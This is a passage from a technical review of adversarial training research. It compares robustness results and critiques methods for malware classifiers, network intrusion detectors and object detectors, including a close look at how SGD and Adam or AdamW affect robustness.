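Detectors that read a file's raw bytes avoid the gap between features and files, because the attacker changes the detector's actual input, but they are still fragile without a defence. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained MalConv, a convolutional detector, against three attacks meant to keep a Windows program working. Broadly, one replaces instructions with equivalent ones, one relocates code, and one appends data to the file.

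The main obstacle was training time. At the speed of earlier work, the instruction-replacement attack took over an hour per file, and one epoch would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues made the attack code faster, limited the replacement and relocation attacks to ten rounds during training, and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. The appending attack was already fast, so it could run for up to 200 rounds.

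Stopping the training attacks early reduced robustness surprisingly little. Training on a single round of code relocation cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, even though the test attack could run for 200 rounds. Training on ten rounds cut it to 9%. The network's gradient still had to guide the search for variants. Training on five rounds of guided relocation cut the success rate to 13%, while random relocation left it at 78%. For instruction replacement, training on random changes did not help at all.

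*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, introduced a faster method called GreedyBlock, which drops the requirement that training files must work. It overwrites the blocks of bytes that most influence the detector's output, which usually breaks the program. It also uses dropout, so that the network relies less on small groups of bytes, and alters only one file per batch.

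The table compares the most robust network from each kind of training. All attacks alter real files, and the relocation and appending figures are for the largest allowed size increase, 5%. The detection rate is for unmodified malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Computing time is the estimated total for a single processor.

| Training | Replacement succeeds | Relocation succeeds | Appending succeeds | Detection rate | Computing time |
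|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Replacement | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Relocation | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appending | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

The diagonal pattern reappears on real files, where each attack succeeds less often against the network trained only on that attack than against those trained only on one of the others. Training on all three attacks gives broader protection, as the mixtures did for Android apps. It also gives partial protection against attacks not used in training. When malware was altered with a separate collection of file changes, such as renamed sections, the network trained on all three attacks caught 49% of it, compared with 23% for the original network.

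GreedyBlock's result suggests that training examples need not be working programs for the robustness to hold on real files. But its 17% worst-case success rate is probably too favourable, because the researchers trained 375 configurations and selected the best one using the same 100 malicious files on which they reported the result. With so few files, the rate also has a standard error of almost four percentage points. Both studies assume that the attacks preserve each program's behaviour, so neither provides the kind of check that Li and colleagues ran on Android.

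All these tests also give the attacker full access to the detector. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* that programs altered to evade one detector generally work less well against others, so an attacker without this access would probably succeed less often. Adversarial training is also risky if the altered files are mislabelled. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) added mislabelled adversarial files amounting to 0.5% of the training data, and evasion of the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

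The 375 GreedyBlock configurations varied the number of altered bytes, two dropout rates and the number of epochs, but not the optimiser. Adding SGD and Adam to such a search would show whether the outer optimiser affects robustness on real files. At 11 days of processor time per network, the search would take far less computation than with the earlier methods.

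## Adversarial training and network design in intrusion detection

Intrusion detectors mostly use continuous features such as durations and byte counts, so an attack can change many of them slightly, whereas attacks on malware detectors add whole features. Researchers have tried to make intrusion detectors harder to evade by training them on perturbed traffic and choosing smaller networks with fewer inputs. Both approaches lower reported evasion rates, but part of the gains is due to weak attacks, false alarms and uneven comparisons.

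### Min-max training on UNSW-NB15

In *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization*, AbouKhamis, Shafiq and Matrawy (2019) applied the training method of Al-Dujaili and colleagues to 82,332 records from UNSW-NB15. They kept 28 features and used Adam to train a network with three hidden ReLU layers. They adapted the method's four inner maximisers, which were designed for binary malware features, to work with continuous ones. BCA, for example, changes one continuous feature at a time.

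A second experiment used principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original features with weighted sums of them, called components, ordered by how much each varies across the data. The network received only the first 16 components as input, which covered 95% of the variation. The table gives the evasion rates under white-box attack.

| Training | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | With PCA, all four attacks |
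|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 64.4% | 98.0–100% |
| dFGSM | 17.5% | 18.0% | 15.7% | 23.0% | 4.1% |
| rFGSM | 23.3% | 19.1% | 28.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% |
| BGA | 21.3% | 22.6% | 21.8% | 22.6% | 2.9–3.0% |
| BCA | 21.5% | 18.9% | 24.2% | 21.6% | 4.6–5.0% |

Without PCA, adversarial training cut evasion from nearly 100% to between 16% and 29% for three of the attacks. The false-alarm rate hardly changed. It was 5.9% with standard training and between 3.7% and 6.6% with the other training methods. The standard network misses 18.4% of unaltered attack records, so ordinary misses probably make up most of the remaining evasion.

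The maximisers rank differently here than on Windows programs, where rFGSM training did best and mean evasion fell as training covered more distinct variants. rFGSM training again covered the most variants, 7.9 per original record compared with 1.3 for dFGSM, but it had the highest mean evasion rate of the four adversarially trained networks, at 23.5%. dFGSM had the lowest, at 18.6%. Counting variants is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring evasion by attacking the network.

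AbouKhamis and colleagues conclude that PCA improves robustness, but their standard network with PCA was still evaded at least 98% of the time, and BCA became more effective against it. The PCA experiment also used different layer sizes, a learning rate ten times lower, smaller batches and more epochs. Together, these changes reduced the standard network's miss rate without an attack from 18.4% to 5.9%. Evasion of the adversarially trained networks fell by a similar amount, from about 20% to about 4%, so this drop may reflect better detection in general rather than greater resistance to attack.

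The paper does not state the perturbation budget, so it is hard to judge how strong the attacks were. With PCA, the network trained on dFGSM missed 4.1% under all four attacks. This could be because the network was very robust or because the attacks barely moved any record towards the threshold.

### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Heydari and Nyarko (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, added two penalties to adversarial training. Their network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, reads 42 features of UNSW-NB15 and trains with Adam. With $x'$ for the perturbed version of a record $x$, the loss is

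$$\ell(x) + \ell(x') + \lambda_a \|\nabla_x \ell(x) - \nabla_x \ell(x')\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \|h(x) - h(x')\|_2^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the output of the last hidden layer. The third term, gradient alignment, penalises differences between the input gradients of the two versions. The fourth, feature smoothing, penalises differences in what the last hidden layer computes from them. The budget for $x'$ rises to 0.2 over 20 epochs, measured in standard deviations of each feature.

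Under PGD with a budget of 0.15, this network kept 83.7% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for a standard network. Nearly all of the gain comes from training on perturbed records, since accuracy under PGD was still 82.25% with both penalties set to zero. The best combination, $\lambda_a = 1$ and $\lambda_s = 0.5$, raised it to 84.07%.

The PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, too little to use the full budget of 0.15. The defended network's accuracy was therefore the same at budgets of 0.10 and 0.15. FGSM, which moves every feature by the full 0.15 in one step, lowered accuracy further, to 80.5%. Earlier the same year, in *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security*, Heydari and Nyarko had run PGD for 150 steps against undefended detectors, but they did not repeat that longer attack on the defended network.

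False alarms are a bigger concern. On clean data, the defended network had 86.0% accuracy, 0.83 precision and 0.98 recall, which implies that it flagged about a third of benign records. A random forest on the same data had 95.2% accuracy, and its figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 7%. Part of the measured robustness may therefore come from a low alarm threshold. The standard network is also a poor baseline, since it reached only 78.6% clean accuracy on a dataset where the networks of Rimbawa and colleagues exceeded 97%.

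*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports a larger improvement from combining several adversarially trained models. The study uses NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several traffic datasets and covers twenty kinds of attack. Alatawi generated adversarial examples with eight methods, including PGD and two query attacks, and tested them on fifteen detectors. The combined model reduced the average attack success rate from 41% to 3%.

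All the adversarial examples were generated against a single substitute network and then transferred to the defended system. Even the query attacks queried the substitute, so the 3% figure does not cover an intruder who can query the defended system. The combined model also has a separate output class for adversarial records, so it can succeed by recognising the traces these attack methods leave. That might not help against an attack that leaves different traces.

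### A penalty on vulnerable layers

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, a paper with the same main title as Heydari and Nyarko's, extended that loss with a penalty for each hidden layer. They call the method layer-wise adversarial robustness using adaptive regularisation (LARAR). It measures how far an attack shifts the output $h_l$ of layer $l$, relative to the size of that output:

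$$V_l = \text{average over the batch of } \frac{\|h_l(x') - h_l(x)\|_2}{\|h_l(x)\|_2} .$$

If an attack changes a layer's output from $(3, 4)$ to $(3, 5)$, for instance, the shift has length 1 and the original output has length 5, so $V_l = 0.2$. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} + 0.3 \sum_l w_l V_l .$$

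The first term averages the classification loss on clean and perturbed records. The auxiliary term trains a small linear classifier on each hidden layer, and the next two terms are the penalties of Heydari and Nyarko. The weights $w_l$ start at 1, and training adjusts them along with the network. Nasir and colleagues intended this to regularise the more vulnerable layers more strongly.

They used UNSW-NB15, the same layer sizes as Heydari and Nyarko, and Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. The next table gives accuracy in both studies, but their budgets differ, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

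| Study and budget | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heydari and Nyarko, 0.15 | Standard | 78.6% | 49.8% | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| | Adversarial, with two penalties | 86.0% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 85.1% |
| Nasir and colleagues, 0.3 | Standard | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| | Adversarial, with two penalties | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| | LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

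Under attack, LARAR scores 4.2 to 4.5 points higher than the earlier method, and it takes 18% more training time per epoch. Its accuracy under the white-box attacks is still only a third, which is worse than guessing between two classes. PGD was again limited to ten steps of 0.01, and it again reduced the adversarially trained networks' accuracy less than FGSM did.

The layer penalty does not work as intended. The slope of the objective with respect to $w_l$ is $0.3\,V_l$, which is never negative, so the optimiser can always lower the loss by lowering $w_l$. Nasir and colleagues define the weights as positive but evidently did not enforce this, since they ended at −19.29 for the first layer and −19.12 for the second. When a layer's weight is negative, the penalty term lowers the loss as the layer shifts more under attack. Nasir and colleagues interpret the more negative value as stronger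 regularisation of the more vulnerable layer.

The weights fell so far because Adam's steps stay close to the learning rate even when a steady gradient is small. With about 1,030 batches in each of 20 epochs, 20,600 steps of 0.001 would take a weight from 1 to about −19.6, close to the reported values. The weights would have turned negative around the end of the first epoch. SGD at the same learning rate would have moved them in proportion to the gradient. With $V_l$ near 0.14, each weight would have fallen by about 0.9 in total and stayed slightly positive. The choice of optimiser probably determined whether this term penalised or rewarded vulnerability, although the more vulnerable layer would get the lower weight under either optimiser.

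Adding only the adaptive term raised accuracy under PGD from 28.7% to 30.9%, and adding only the auxiliary classifiers raised it to 30.0%. The adaptive term had the wrong sign for most of training, so its gain is hard to attribute to protecting vulnerable layers. That gain could be due to chance, since Nasir and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

They also propose flagging an incoming record as adversarial if its $V_l$ is too high. But computing $V_l$ requires both the original record and the altered one. A deployed detector receives only the incoming record, so it would need another reference to compare that record with.

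### Depth, inputs and activation

elShehaby and Matrawy approached the problem from the other side and asked whether a detector's design could make it robust without adversarial training. They began with depth. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* compared networks with one to five hidden layers on 78 features of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of simulated company traffic, and on MNIST digits. All five traffic detectors found at least 99.9% of unmodified attack flows.

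| Hidden layers | Attack flows detected, FGSM 0.06 | Attack flows detected, FGSM 0.1 | MNIST accuracy, FGSM 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 70.0% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 32.5% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 0.0% | 45.1% |

Adding layers made the traffic detectors much easier to evade but had no such effect on the digit classifiers. Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure to detect attacks. The five-layer detector still had 80% accuracy when it missed every attack, because most of the test traffic was benign.

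The deeper networks were also wider. The one-layer network had 64 hidden units, while the five-layer network had layers of 64, 128, 512, 128 and 64 units and about 30 times as many weights, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of size. It also relied on FGSM, so its results needed confirmation with stronger attacks.

In a 2026 draft circulated for comment, elShehaby and Matrawy extended the comparison to about 2,200 configurations. They used a version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in which other researchers had corrected labels and features. The networks had one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 inputs, and ReLU, tanh or ELU units, with or without 50% dropout. Tanh maps its input to between −1 and 1, while ELU resembles ReLU but curves smoothly below zero. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and BIM at several budgets.

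Averaged over the other settings, the attack success rate rose with every added layer and was clearly lowest for ReLU. Dropout made little difference, unlike in the MNIST experiment of Burkard and Lagesse, where it had a larger effect than any optimiser. Using fewer inputs generally lowered the success rate, but at budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 the attack succeeded more often against networks with 12 inputs than against those with 30. The 12-input networks were also worse on clean traffic, with F1 scores between 0.960 and 0.978, compared with at least 0.995 for networks with 30 or more inputs.

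A linear detector shows why extra inputs can hurt under an L∞ budget. Its tolerance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Without a constant term, this is a weighted average of how strongly each input supports the right answer. Two equally weighted inputs with values of 2 give a tolerance of 2. Adding two inputs with values of 0.5 and the same weights lowers it to 1.25, although the score rises. elShehaby and Matrawy kept the inputs that best separated the classes, so larger sets add weaker ones. The formula does not explain the exception at 12 inputs, where the average should be highest. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that any change to so few inputs is bound to disturb an important one.

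The advantage of fewer inputs also depends on how one measures the size of the attack. If each feature can change by up to 0.5, the total L2 change can reach 2.7 with 30 inputs and 5.5 with 123. Limiting the total L2 change instead would allow the same total change against both networks.

### Can a simple network replace adversarial training?

elShehaby and Matrawy claim that it can. They compared an undefended network with one hidden ReLU layer and 30 inputs to adversarially trained networks with four and five hidden layers and all 123 inputs. At a budget of 0.5, the attack success rate was below 30% for the simple network. It was above 50% and 60% for the two deep ReLU networks and close to 100% for those with tanh or ELU.

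The simple network differed from the deep ones in depth, inputs and training method, so its better results don't show that adversarial training adds little. To test that, elShehaby and Matrawy would have had to train the simple network adversarially too and see whether its attack success rate fell.

They also give no settings for the adversarial training, so the deep networks may have been poorly defended. The training budget can matter greatly. *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* tested its effect on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of KDD Cup 1999, using a network with two hidden layers trained by Adam. PGD cut the undefended network's accuracy from 99.6% to 8.9%. Training on PGD examples with larger budgets improved robustness up to a point, with a slight loss of clean accuracy. Raising the share of adversarial examples from 30% to 90% helped only when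 the training budget was 0.7. A network trained with a small budget could therefore do badly at a test budget of 0.5 even if a better training budget would have protected it.

ElShehaby and Matrawy do not name the optimiser or say whether all 2,200 configurations used the same one. The other detectors in this section whose optimiser is known all used Adam. If the optimiser or its learning rate varied with depth, that variation could explain some of the apparent effect of depth. Even a fixed learning rate may suit a shallow network better than a deep one.

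It is also unclear whether ReLU made the networks robust or only made the attacks fail, since elShehaby and Matrawy credit gradient masking. But their explanation is doubtful for a shallow network. FGSM, PGD and BIM use only the signs of gradients, so even a tiny gradient is enough to guide them. With one hidden layer of 64 units, the zero gradients of inactive ReLU units would stop the attack only if all 64 were inactive for the same record. A flat loss is a more plausible cause. ReLU outputs are unbounded, unlike tanh outputs, so a ReLU network may more easily reach scores large enough to flatten the loss, as in the rescaled hand-worked network.

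The confidence measurements do not settle the question of masking. elShehaby and Matrawy report that attacks greatly reduced the shallow networks' confidence but barely reduced that of the deep ones, which they take to mean that deep networks give confident wrong answers. Yet they define the reduction as the fall in the probability of the correct class, and a confident wrong answer would make that fall large. If the result for the shallow networks is right, the attacks did find useful gradients in those networks, which counts against masking. A query attack, or adversarial examples transferred from tanh to ReLU networks, would test for masking more directly, but they tried neither. They also ran no attack adapted to ReLU, such as one that follows the raw score instead of the loss.

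The altered records may not describe possible traffic either. The 123 inputs include columns that are 1 if a flow uses a certain protocol or goes to a certain region, and 0 otherwise. The attacks were not restricted to valid values, so they could set these columns to fractions, which real traffic never produces. If the larger input sets contain more such columns, the extra vulnerability of the 123-input networks could come partly from changes that no intruder can make. The 30-input network might also keep features that an intruder can easily control, because the selection considered only how well features separate the classes.

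In the earlier depth study, elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a test on features also covers real attacks, because every real attack ultimately changes the features. As with malware, this holds for a detector that withstands every change within the budget. It does not justify ranking two detectors that both fail, because the feature vectors that defeat one of them might all be ones that real traffic could not produce.

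Designers of small traffic detectors have little need to choose between a simple network and adversarial training. The simple network took about 8 seconds to train. On their own data, Heydari and Nyarko's adversarial training took 18 seconds, compared with 12 for their standard network. The extra computing time is therefore a weak reason to skip adversarial training for a detector of this size.

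## Training object detectors against adversarial images

An object detector's training loss is the sum of a classification loss and a box-location loss, and an attacker can raise either one. Researchers have tried several ways of combining the two losses in adversarial training, but a detector's initial weights have affected its robustness more. The choice between SGD and AdamW matters mainly when the learning rate is high enough to overwrite those weights.

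### Mean average precision

The usual measure for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP). Robust accuracy does not suit them because an image can contain several objects and the detector can return any number of boxes. Under mAP, a predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object closely enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a 10-by-10 box is shifted 2 pixels sideways from a true box of the same size, the IoU is 80/120 = 0.67. At 4 pixels it is 60/140 = 0.43, which is below the common threshold of 0.5, so the box counts as an error.

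Suppose that the test images contain three people. The detector returns three "person" boxes which, in order of confidence, are correct, wrong and correct, and it misses the third person. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, so it is 1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second. Average precision takes the mean over all three people, with zero for the missed one:

$$\frac{1 + 2/3 + 0}{3} = 0.56 .$$

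The mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes, though benchmarks smooth the precision values slightly differently. Average precision falls to 0.17 if an attack hides the person in the most confident box, and to 0.33 if it instead adds a false box with the highest confidence.

Since mAP uses the whole ranking, it avoids the choice of alarm threshold that complicates comparisons of intrusion detectors. However, it does not show whether a detector failed to locate objects or to label them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds one measure that ignores class labels and another that counts how many real objects get the right label. On YOLOv3, a convolutional detector, an attack designed to change labels lowered the first measure by 19.5% and the second by 51.0%.

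### When the two losses disagree

The classification and location losses have separate gradients with respect to the image. For example, in a two-pixel image, the classification gradient might be $(3, -1)$ and the location gradient $(-1, 2)$. Their sum is $(2, 1)$, so FGSM on the total loss raises both pixels, while FGSM on either loss alone would lower one of them. The table gives the change in each loss, in multiples of the L∞ budget $\epsilon$.

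| Loss attacked | Pixel changes | Classification loss | Location loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | $(+, -)$ | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Location | $(-, +)$ | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Sum of both | $(+, +)$ | +2 | +1 | +3 |

The summed attack achieves half of the possible rise in the classification loss and a third of the possible rise in the location loss. It still raises the total loss the most, as it must when the losses are roughly linear. However, a detection fails if either its label or its box location is wrong, so attacking the losses separately to ruin one task may do more damage than slightly weakening both.

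Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the two gradients on real images and found that they differed in size and were only partly aligned. The gradients conflicted less than in the two-pixel example, because an attack on either loss also hurt the other task. The two tasks share most of the network and therefore many of its weaknesses.

One loss can also grow until it dominates the sum. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) points out that this can happen because each loss is unbounded, and proposes clipping each one.

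### Choosing between two perturbations

Zhang and Wang's method makes two adversarial versions of each training image and keeps one:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Take one FGSM step that raises the classification loss and, from the same starting point, another that raises the location loss.
3. Compute the total loss on both results and keep the image with the higher total.
4. Update the weights with SGD to lower the total loss on that image.

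In the two-pixel example, the method would keep the classification attack, which totals +1, and would never evaluate the summed attack, which totals +3.

The experiments used SSD, a convolutional detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass, trained from scratch on about 16,000 images from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes. Training used a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. The L∞ budget was 8/255. The table gives mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5. DAG and RAP are attacks from earlier work that were not used in training.

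| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Location attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification attack only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Location attack only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Attack on the sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Choice of two attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

The selection rule gives the best result against three of the four attacks and nearly the best against the fourth, but clean mAP falls by 24 points. Training on the summed attack is worse than the selection rule in every column. Training on location attacks protected slightly better against classification attacks than training on classification attacks did. Training on classification attacks also protected better against location attacks than training on location attacks did, by a wider margin. The malware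 detectors, in contrast, were best protected against an attack by training on that same attack.

The selection rule's advantage disappeared under a stronger attack. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, point out that earlier evaluations used PGD with steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. They retrained SSD with several methods and attacked it with 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. Under the classification attack, SSD kept 19.6% mAP when trained with the selection rule, 20.7% with the summed loss and 21.0% with the class-aware method. With a fourth defence, previously reported at 41.5%, it kept only 0.7%.

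The retrained detectors started from weights trained on clean images, whereas Zhang and Wang trained theirs from scratch, so the attack's step size may not explain the whole difference. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) still gives some support to separating the losses. It found that training on attacks against the total loss did no better than training on attacks against the classification loss alone, and it adopted Zhang and Wang's rule.

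### Starting from a robust backbone

Most of an object detector is its backbone, a network that extracts features from the image. Engineers usually take a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tune the whole detector on images with labelled boxes. Earlier defences applied adversarial training only during fine-tuning. Li, Chen and Hu instead started from a ResNet-50 backbone that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet.

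Fine-tuning used "free" adversarial training to save time. This method uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeats each batch four times to let the perturbation develop. It takes about as long as standard training. Full adversarial training with ten PGD steps took about ten times as long and gave almost the same robustness.

For Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector that proposes regions and then classifies them, the complete recipe raised clean mAP from 58.5% to 69.7% and mAP under the classification attack from 19.0% to 32.2%. The recipe also changed the optimiser and lowered the backbone's learning rate, but most of the gain comes from the robust backbone, which alone raised mAP under attack to 29.0% with SGD and the learning rate unchanged.

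A smaller experiment suggests why the backbone matters so much. Li, Chen and Hu adversarially fine-tuned either the first or the second half of an image classifier and froze the rest. Accuracy under PGD was 38.6% when they trained the first half and 9.9% when they trained the second. They argue that this is because perturbations grow from layer to layer, so the early layers need to suppress them.

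### SGD and AdamW in fine-tuning

The same study contains the only direct comparison found between optimisers in adversarially trained object detectors. Within each row of the next table, the starting weights and the backbone's relative learning rate are the same. The results are for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Backbone's earlier training | Backbone learning rate | Clean, SGD | Clean, AdamW | Classification attack, SGD | Classification attack, AdamW |
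|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet images | Full | 44.6 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 18.3 |
| Clean detection images | Full | 58.5 | 54.2 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet images | Full | 64.7 | 54.2 | 29.0 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial ImageNet images | One tenth | 67.9 | 69.7 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Adversarial ImageNet images | Zero (frozen) | 61.9 | 64.5 | 28.8 | 30.0 |

Under attack, AdamW leads by 1.0 to 2.6 points in four rows and trails by 7.8 points in the other. It trails with the robust backbone at the full learning rate, where it scores barely higher than it does with a backbone trained on clean images. In that setting, AdamW seems to have erased most of the backbone's initial robustness.

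The update rules may explain this. SGD used a base learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, while AdamW used a base learning rate of 0.0001. If a weight's gradient is steady, SGD moves it by about 0.1 times the gradient at each step, while AdamW moves it by about 0.0001 whatever the gradient's size. AdamW therefore moves a weight further when the gradient is below 0.001. If most backbone gradients were that small, AdamW would have carried the backbone further from its robust starting point.

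These pairs do not completely isolate the effect of the optimiser, because the learning rate changes too. Some difference in learning rate is unavoidable, since the two methods scale their steps differently, but Li, Chen and Hu used only one base rate for each and did not tune them separately. They also give no measure of variation between training runs, so the one-point leads could be due to chance. They chose AdamW because modern detectors use it, and they acknowledge that work on image classifiers recommends SGD with momentum for adversarial training.

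Two further ablations changed only AdamW's settings. The first varied just the backbone's learning rate. Under the classification attack, mAP was between 30.0% and 32.2% for rates from zero to a tenth of the base rate, then fell to 28.5% at a fifth and 21.2% at the full rate. The second doubled the length of training, which raised clean mAP by 0.4 points and lowered mAP under attack by 1.0.

The learning rate of the backbone had a larger effect than the choice of optimiser. An engineer who fine-tunes a robust backbone with AdamW should lower that rate or freeze the backbone, while SGD appears less sensitive to it. Zhang and Wang used only SGD, and Winter and colleagues fine-tuned every detector at a rate of 0.0001, so neither study tested this.

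### Newer defences

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on images altered by different adversarial attacks. For YOLOv3, the best mixture combined OSFD, which disrupts both boxes and labels, with EBAD, which changes labels. Training on this mixture raised mAP under OSFD from 6.6% to 68.9%, while mAP on clean images fell only from 75.8% to 73.0%.

These figures look far better than the 32.2% that Li, Chen and Hu report, but the test was probably easier. The detector trained on OSFD alone scored slightly higher on images altered by another attack (73.9%) than on clean ones (73.5%). An attack on the defended weights would probably have lowered the score, so the altered images may have been made by attacking the original detector.

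Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, extended the robust-backbone recipe to attacks that someone could print and wear. They trained on small, strong patches combined with faint changes to the whole image. Their Faster R-CNN detected people with an average precision of 60.2% and 56.4% under two attacks that use patterned clothing. Doubling the patch size in training sharply reduced robustness, possibly because large patches hide too much of the object.

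*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) limited the Lipschitz constant of SSD's backbone and classification output. With adversarial training, the constrained detector scored up to 15 mAP points higher than an adversarially trained SSD under attacks not used in training. The constraint prevents the detector from loading pre-trained weights, so it cannot use the robust backbones that helped Li, Chen and Hu most. Lébé and colleagues also left out transformer-based detectors because there is no settled way to limit the Lipschitz constant of self-attention, the operation that lets each part of an image draw on the others.

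### Transformer-based detectors

Detectors in the DETR family use attention to predict a set of objects directly. Engineers commonly train them with AdamW, while older convolutional detectors used SGD. If DETR-type detectors proved more robust, the cause could be the architecture, the optimizer, or both.

Winter and colleagues tested seven detectors with standard training. The table shows how much of its clean mAP each of four detectors lost on OSFD images made for another network. The Mask R-CNN used to make the images in the last column has a backbone from the Swin family of transformers.

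| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Loss, images made for YOLOv3 | Loss, images made for Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6% | 27.3% | 40.2% |

DINO, a descendant of DETR, resists these attacks much better than the other detectors. But DETR does no better than Faster R-CNN, which has the same backbone, so the type of detector alone cannot explain DINO's result. DINO also loses more accuracy when the adversarial images are generated using a network with a related backbone. This agrees with Li, Chen and Hu, who found that attacks transfer more easily between detectors that share a backbone.

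DINO's advantage disappears when the attacker has access to its gradients. The white-box attack in *Corrupting Attention* (2026) targets the attention mechanism with L∞-bounded perturbations. It reduced DINO's mAP from 56.8 to 1.44 and DETR's from 42.1 to 0.97. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) had concluded that attention gives no extra protection.

The choice of attack can also bias a comparison. According to *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin et al., 2025), earlier attacks either worked only on convolutional detectors or were weak against transformers. The paper's attack works on both, but it is easily weakened. Winter and colleagues found that the attack cut DETR's mAP to 13.2%, but that resizing the altered images to their original dimensions restored mAP to 66.6%.

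A comparison is fairer when all the detectors use the same optimiser and backbone. Li, Chen and Hu compared detectors this way on COCO, which has 80 classes, using AdamW and a perturbation budget of 4/255. FCOS is a one-pass convolutional detector, and DN-DETR is a variant of DETR. The figures are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 under the classification attack, after adversarial training that started from robust backbones.

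| Backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.5% | 25.2% | 27.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 32.4% | 31.7% | 32.0% |

With ResNet-50, DN-DETR scores 2.2 points higher than Faster R-CNN when both are trained with AdamW. A gap of that size between an SGD-trained Faster R-CNN and an AdamW-trained DN-DETR could therefore arise without any effect from the optimiser. Published detectors usually also differ in backbone, pre-training data and image size. *KDAT* (Levi et al., 2025) reports that its defence adds 10 to 15 mAP points on adversarial examples for Faster R-CNN and DETR, but a gain in both families does not show which optimiser suits either one.

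Separating the effects would require training each type of detector with both SGD and AdamW, tuning the learning rates separately, and attacking all the trained detectors with the same white-box methods. The optimiser used to pre-train the backbone should also be tested. When Li, Chen and Hu swapped one adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T for another with the same architecture but a different training recipe, mAP under attack changed by 2.2 to 3.1 points, more than the gap between SGD and AdamW at the best backbone learning rate. Nobody appears to have varied only the optimiser during pre-training.
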